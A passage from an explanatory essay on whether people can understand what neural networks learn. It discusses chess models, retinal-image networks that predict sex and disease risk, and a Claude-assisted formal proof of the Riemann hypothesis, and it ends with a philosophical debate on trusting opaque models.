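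Another chess network gives some reason to expect more ideas of this kind. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a 270-million-parameter model that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play, accuracy fell to 50–65%. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may store familiar ones in a form nobody has thought to look for, as happened with "mine" and "yours" in the Othello model.

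### Telling men's eyes from women's

Chess is convenient for this work because AlphaZero can supply any number of examples and an answer to each. Medical images are harder. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues trained a network on about 1.8 million photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It could predict a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97, though eye doctors had not known that the photographs contained this information. Attention maps highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of the sampled pictures and blood vessels in 71%, but they did not show doctors what to look for there.

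The signal seems to carry over to other hospitals. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot and colleagues trained a network on 84,743 photographs from a British research collection. Its accuracy was 86.5% on new photographs from the same collection and 78.6% on 252 from a specialist eye hospital. Most of that drop came from patients with disease of the fovea, the spot used for sharp vision, for whom accuracy was 69.4%. On healthy eyes from the hospital, accuracy was 85.4%, almost as high as on the British collection.

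Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, looked for differences that people could see. They used pictures of a network's behaviour to form guesses, then tested those guesses on real eyes without using the network.

The researchers trained their own network on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. They made attention maps and had the network alter photographs so that it would rate them as more male or more female. The "male" versions repeatedly gained thick, tube-like structures resembling blood vessels, and the edge of the optic disc became sharper. From these impressions, the researchers wrote 14 measurable hypotheses, for example that men's vessels have more branches.

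They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs and kept nine. They then tested the nine on 400 more photographs, correcting for the number of tests, and five passed. Male eyes had a longer network of vessels with more branches and more nodes (the points that link branches), more vessel cover in the upper quarter nearest the temple, and a darker area around the optic disc. The four that failed included the size of the optic disc, which had looked like one of the clearer differences in the first 100 photographs. An earlier team had compared about 40 measurements on one set of images without such a correction, which makes chance findings likely.

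Finally, 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs tried to pick the male eye from pairs. They judged 100 pairs before and 100 pairs after about 15 minutes of training, which consisted of a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback. AUC measures how often a network would choose correctly from such pairs, so people's scores can be compared directly with the networks'.

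| | Chance of picking the male eye from a pair |
|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists before training | 52% |
| Ophthalmologists after training | 66% |
| Non-experts before training | 52% |
| Non-experts after training | 66% |
| Delavari and colleagues' network, two sets of test images | 66% and 73% |
| Poplin and colleagues' network | 97% |

People scored about as well as the small network, but their improvement over guessing was only about a third of the large network's. What else Poplin and colleagues' network uses is still unknown. Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with research on telling the sex of day-old chicks, in which beginners performed as well as professionals once someone had shown them which feature to look for. In both cases, the feature may be hard to find but easy to apply.

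The researchers take the similar scores as consistent with people having adopted everything the small network had learned, but similar scores don't show that people and the network used the same features. The researchers didn't test this directly by changing the five features in photographs, for instance by darkening the ring around the optic disc, and checking whether the network's answer changed.

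People also did slightly better than the five differences should allow. The largest of the five in the second test, the number of nodes, was 0.30 standard deviations. If the measurements in both sexes follow bell curves of equal width, someone who always picked the eye with more nodes would be right about 58% of the time. Combining all five differences perfectly would reach only about 65% even if they were independent, and they aren't, because a vessel network with more branches also has more nodes. The test pairs may have been clearer than average, or the practice pairs may have taught people something that the presentation didn't mention. A group that practised with feedback but never saw the presentation would help to settle this.

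The photographs also lacked information about ethnicity, which could differ between the men and women in a collection. VCHRI's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes related blindness risk prevention* (2026) describes a follow-up by the same group, using photographs of eyes damaged by diabetes. The researchers matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, disease severity and blood sugar, so that the network could not use any of these to infer sex.

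### Features from scientific models

Sex is on every patient's record, so researchers could check the retinal findings against a known answer. Physicists have had the same advantage. Boge describes a method by Faucett and colleagues that uses a network's decisions to guide the choice among variables physicists already understand, until those variables can predict the presence of a signal on their own. Wetzel (2025) used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to turn what a network had learned into an expression people can read. Physicists already understood the data in both cases, so they could tell whether the extraction had worked, but the extracted feature was unlikely to be new.

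When researchers don't know in advance what feature a model uses, they have had more success confirming that its predictions hold up than identifying the feature. *Deep learning-derived retinal biomarker associated with diabetes-related amputation in type 2 diabetes* uses a network trained on 216,152 retinal photographs, each paired with a measurement of calcium in the patient's heart arteries. The network uses only a photograph to score the probability of such calcium from 0 to 100. Other researchers had tested the score in three groups of patients of several ethnicities, none of them from the training data. It predicted heart attacks and similar events about as well as a CT scan of the arteries, and better than an ultrasound of the neck. The paper also reports that common types of retinal camera give equivalent scores, which makes it less likely that the score depends on an artefact of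 one manufacturer's equipment.

This is good evidence that the network has found something in the eye that generalises, but it only confirms the score as a whole. A doctor who receives a score of 70 hasn't learned what to look for in the photograph. The results in the three outside groups would have been the same whether the network relied on one familiar sign or a hundred unfamiliar ones.

Reading such a score may not produce a new concept anyway. *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods* (Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues, 2026) reviews programs that learn what healthy retinas look like and flag whatever differs. These programs have found signs of disease that doctors already used, but have yet to find new ones. Rediscovering known signs helps check the method, but only weakly supports Boge's expectation that networks hold many features for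 which people have no concept. However, a method judged by whether doctors recognise its findings will tend to favour familiar ones.

### A proof that a computer can check and people can't yet follow

People have no explanation for the retinal score and no guarantee that it will work at the next hospital, which might be different. There is now a case in mathematics where people have the guarantee but still lack the explanation. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given point can differ from a standard estimate.

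The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on it the next day and found every step valid. The organisations behind Lean and its main library declared "full confidence" in the proof. People still have to check that the statement at the end says what Riemann meant, but it is short and readable.

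There was no accompanying paper. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first said a written version was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted that he was joking and that it was about 60,000. He added that most of it was probably unnecessary.

A much smaller example shows how a proof can establish a result without explaining it. The first four odd numbers, 1, 3, 5 and 7, add up to 16, which is 4². To prove that the first n odd numbers always add up to n², it is enough to check that this holds for n = 1 and that adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, turns n² into (n + 1)². Someone who lays out counters in a square can also see why, because each odd number is the number of counters in the L-shaped border that makes the square one larger. The first proof has only two steps, but when a proof runs to thousands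 of pages, a reader can confirm every step and still have no idea how the argument works.

So far, mathematicians say they have learned little about prime numbers from the proof beyond the fact that the Riemann hypothesis is true. That fact is valuable in itself, because many results that had been proved by assuming the hypothesis now hold without that assumption. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's own account, which others can use as a starting point. He guided the search from a simpler setting to one in which two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

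Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the proof to "Move 37", a move by a Go program in 2016 that at first baffled expert players. Yates thinks the proof will mark the moment when people realised that AI had overtaken them in mathematics.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) distinguishes finding and verifying a proof from understanding it. The institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, accepts that a proof "had been found and formally verified", but expects that reaching "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. The principles behind its prize rules cover both correctness and the wide acceptance that comes from understanding. The institute is hopeful, and says it has enjoyed watching people's understanding develop since the claims in September that another of its problems, on the flow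 of fluids, had been settled. Landymore reports more doubt, with many mathematicians unsure whether long machine-written proofs can teach them anything.

Understanding can also come without a valid proof. Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* describes how a failed AI attempt on the Riemann hypothesis led a mathematician to a breakthrough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, mentions a 940-page manuscript on the same problem, written by a person, Alessandro Masullo, for people to read. Masullo considers it far from ready.

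Every term in the proof has a definition, so a patient reader can find out exactly what any line means. If the proof contains a new idea, it is written somewhere in the 17 million lines, and readers have to recognise it. An unreadable feature in a network, by contrast, comes with no definition, so researchers have to construct one and then test whether it is right.

### Does it matter if nobody understands?

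The retinal score and the proof both work without anyone knowing why. Philosophers disagree about what is lost when that explanation is missing. Inkeri Koskinen argues that science depends on trust between people who can answer for their claims. If a researcher uses an opaque program to classify data, someone must be able to explain, when asked, what the classifications are based on. If nobody can, she thinks there are no rational grounds for trusting the researcher's results, because the program can't be responsible for them and the researcher can't take informed responsibility for how the program works.

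Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that this would rule out trusting human scientists too. People can't observe their own minds at work, and irrelevant features can influence their judgements without their noticing. (The questioners in von Osten's courtyard are an extreme example.) To justify a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, a neuroradiologist can point to plaques in the scan, describe her training and cite her past accuracy. If that is enough, he argues, then a map of the important features, details of the training and a measure of accuracy can provide the same kind of justification for a program's output.

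This is his strongest argument, and it defeats any demand for a complete account of how a conclusion was reached. But Koskinen also has a strong answer, which is that the two cases differ because explanations made after the fact don't let anyone check whether a program's classifications were acceptable. The neuroradiologist can persuade her colleagues by pointing to plaques because medicine already connects plaques with Alzheimer's disease. Her colleagues can look at the scan, disagree with her and say why. They have no such basis for disagreeing with a map that highlights a patch of retina in which nobody can see anything.

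Rather than rely on a single map, Peters lists several checks, such as comparing explanation methods, hiding the highlighted features, and altering them to see whether the output changes. Comparing methods is a weaker check than he suggests, because all five methods in Clark and colleagues' experiment highlighted a watermark even for networks that had never learned to use one. Altering the features gives better evidence, as it did for the copyright tag.

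Peters also denies holding that reliability is enough. One of his conditions for trusting developers is that the explanations of their model are understandable, plausible and sufficiently faithful to what the model does. An Actually Smart Hans predictor would have trouble meeting this condition, because a faithful explanation would refer to a feature that people have no concept for, and an understandable one would have to leave the feature out or replace it with something familiar. Peters suggests that trust comes in degrees, so he could allow limited trust in such a predictor. But his conditions would not allow full trust until someone had made the feature readable.

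Boge's objection is different from Koskinen's. He accepts that extensive testing may justify relying on a network's outputs without any insight into how it works. But he denies that science can stop there, because he takes its ultimate aim to be understanding. Some philosophers he cites disagree, including Alexander Bird, who holds that science aims at knowledge. The Riemann proof has already achieved the aim Bird describes, but on Boge's view the main work is still to come. Boge answers that people value knowledge for the understanding it can lead to.

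Boge allows for other aims outside science. In court, for example, the aim is to establish who is responsible. He discusses an imagined company whose hiring program ranks a Black woman last because of her race. If the program's explanation shows this and an employee rejects her anyway, that employee can be held accountable. The case for doing without understanding is strongest in medical practice, where saving lives may matter more.

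*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects examples of medical explanations that did harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue in cancer patients because they thought this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. Doctors also gave some patients drugs to prevent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, which increased deaths from irregular heartbeats. In both cases, doctors trusted a plausible mechanism until comparing outcomes revealed the mistake, so a patient choosing between a convincing explanation and a well-run trial should choose the trial.

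Boge could fairly reply that those surgeons had a false theory, which isn't understanding, but this doesn't help a doctor who can't yet tell which theories are false. A better reply is that a trial covers only the kinds of patient who took part, and knowing which feature a predictor uses helps doctors judge who else it will work for. Korot and colleagues' network was much less accurate on eyes with disease of the fovea. Doctors could have predicted this if they had known that the network relied on the fovea. The researchers discovered the weakness only because they had photographs of diseased eyes to test it on.
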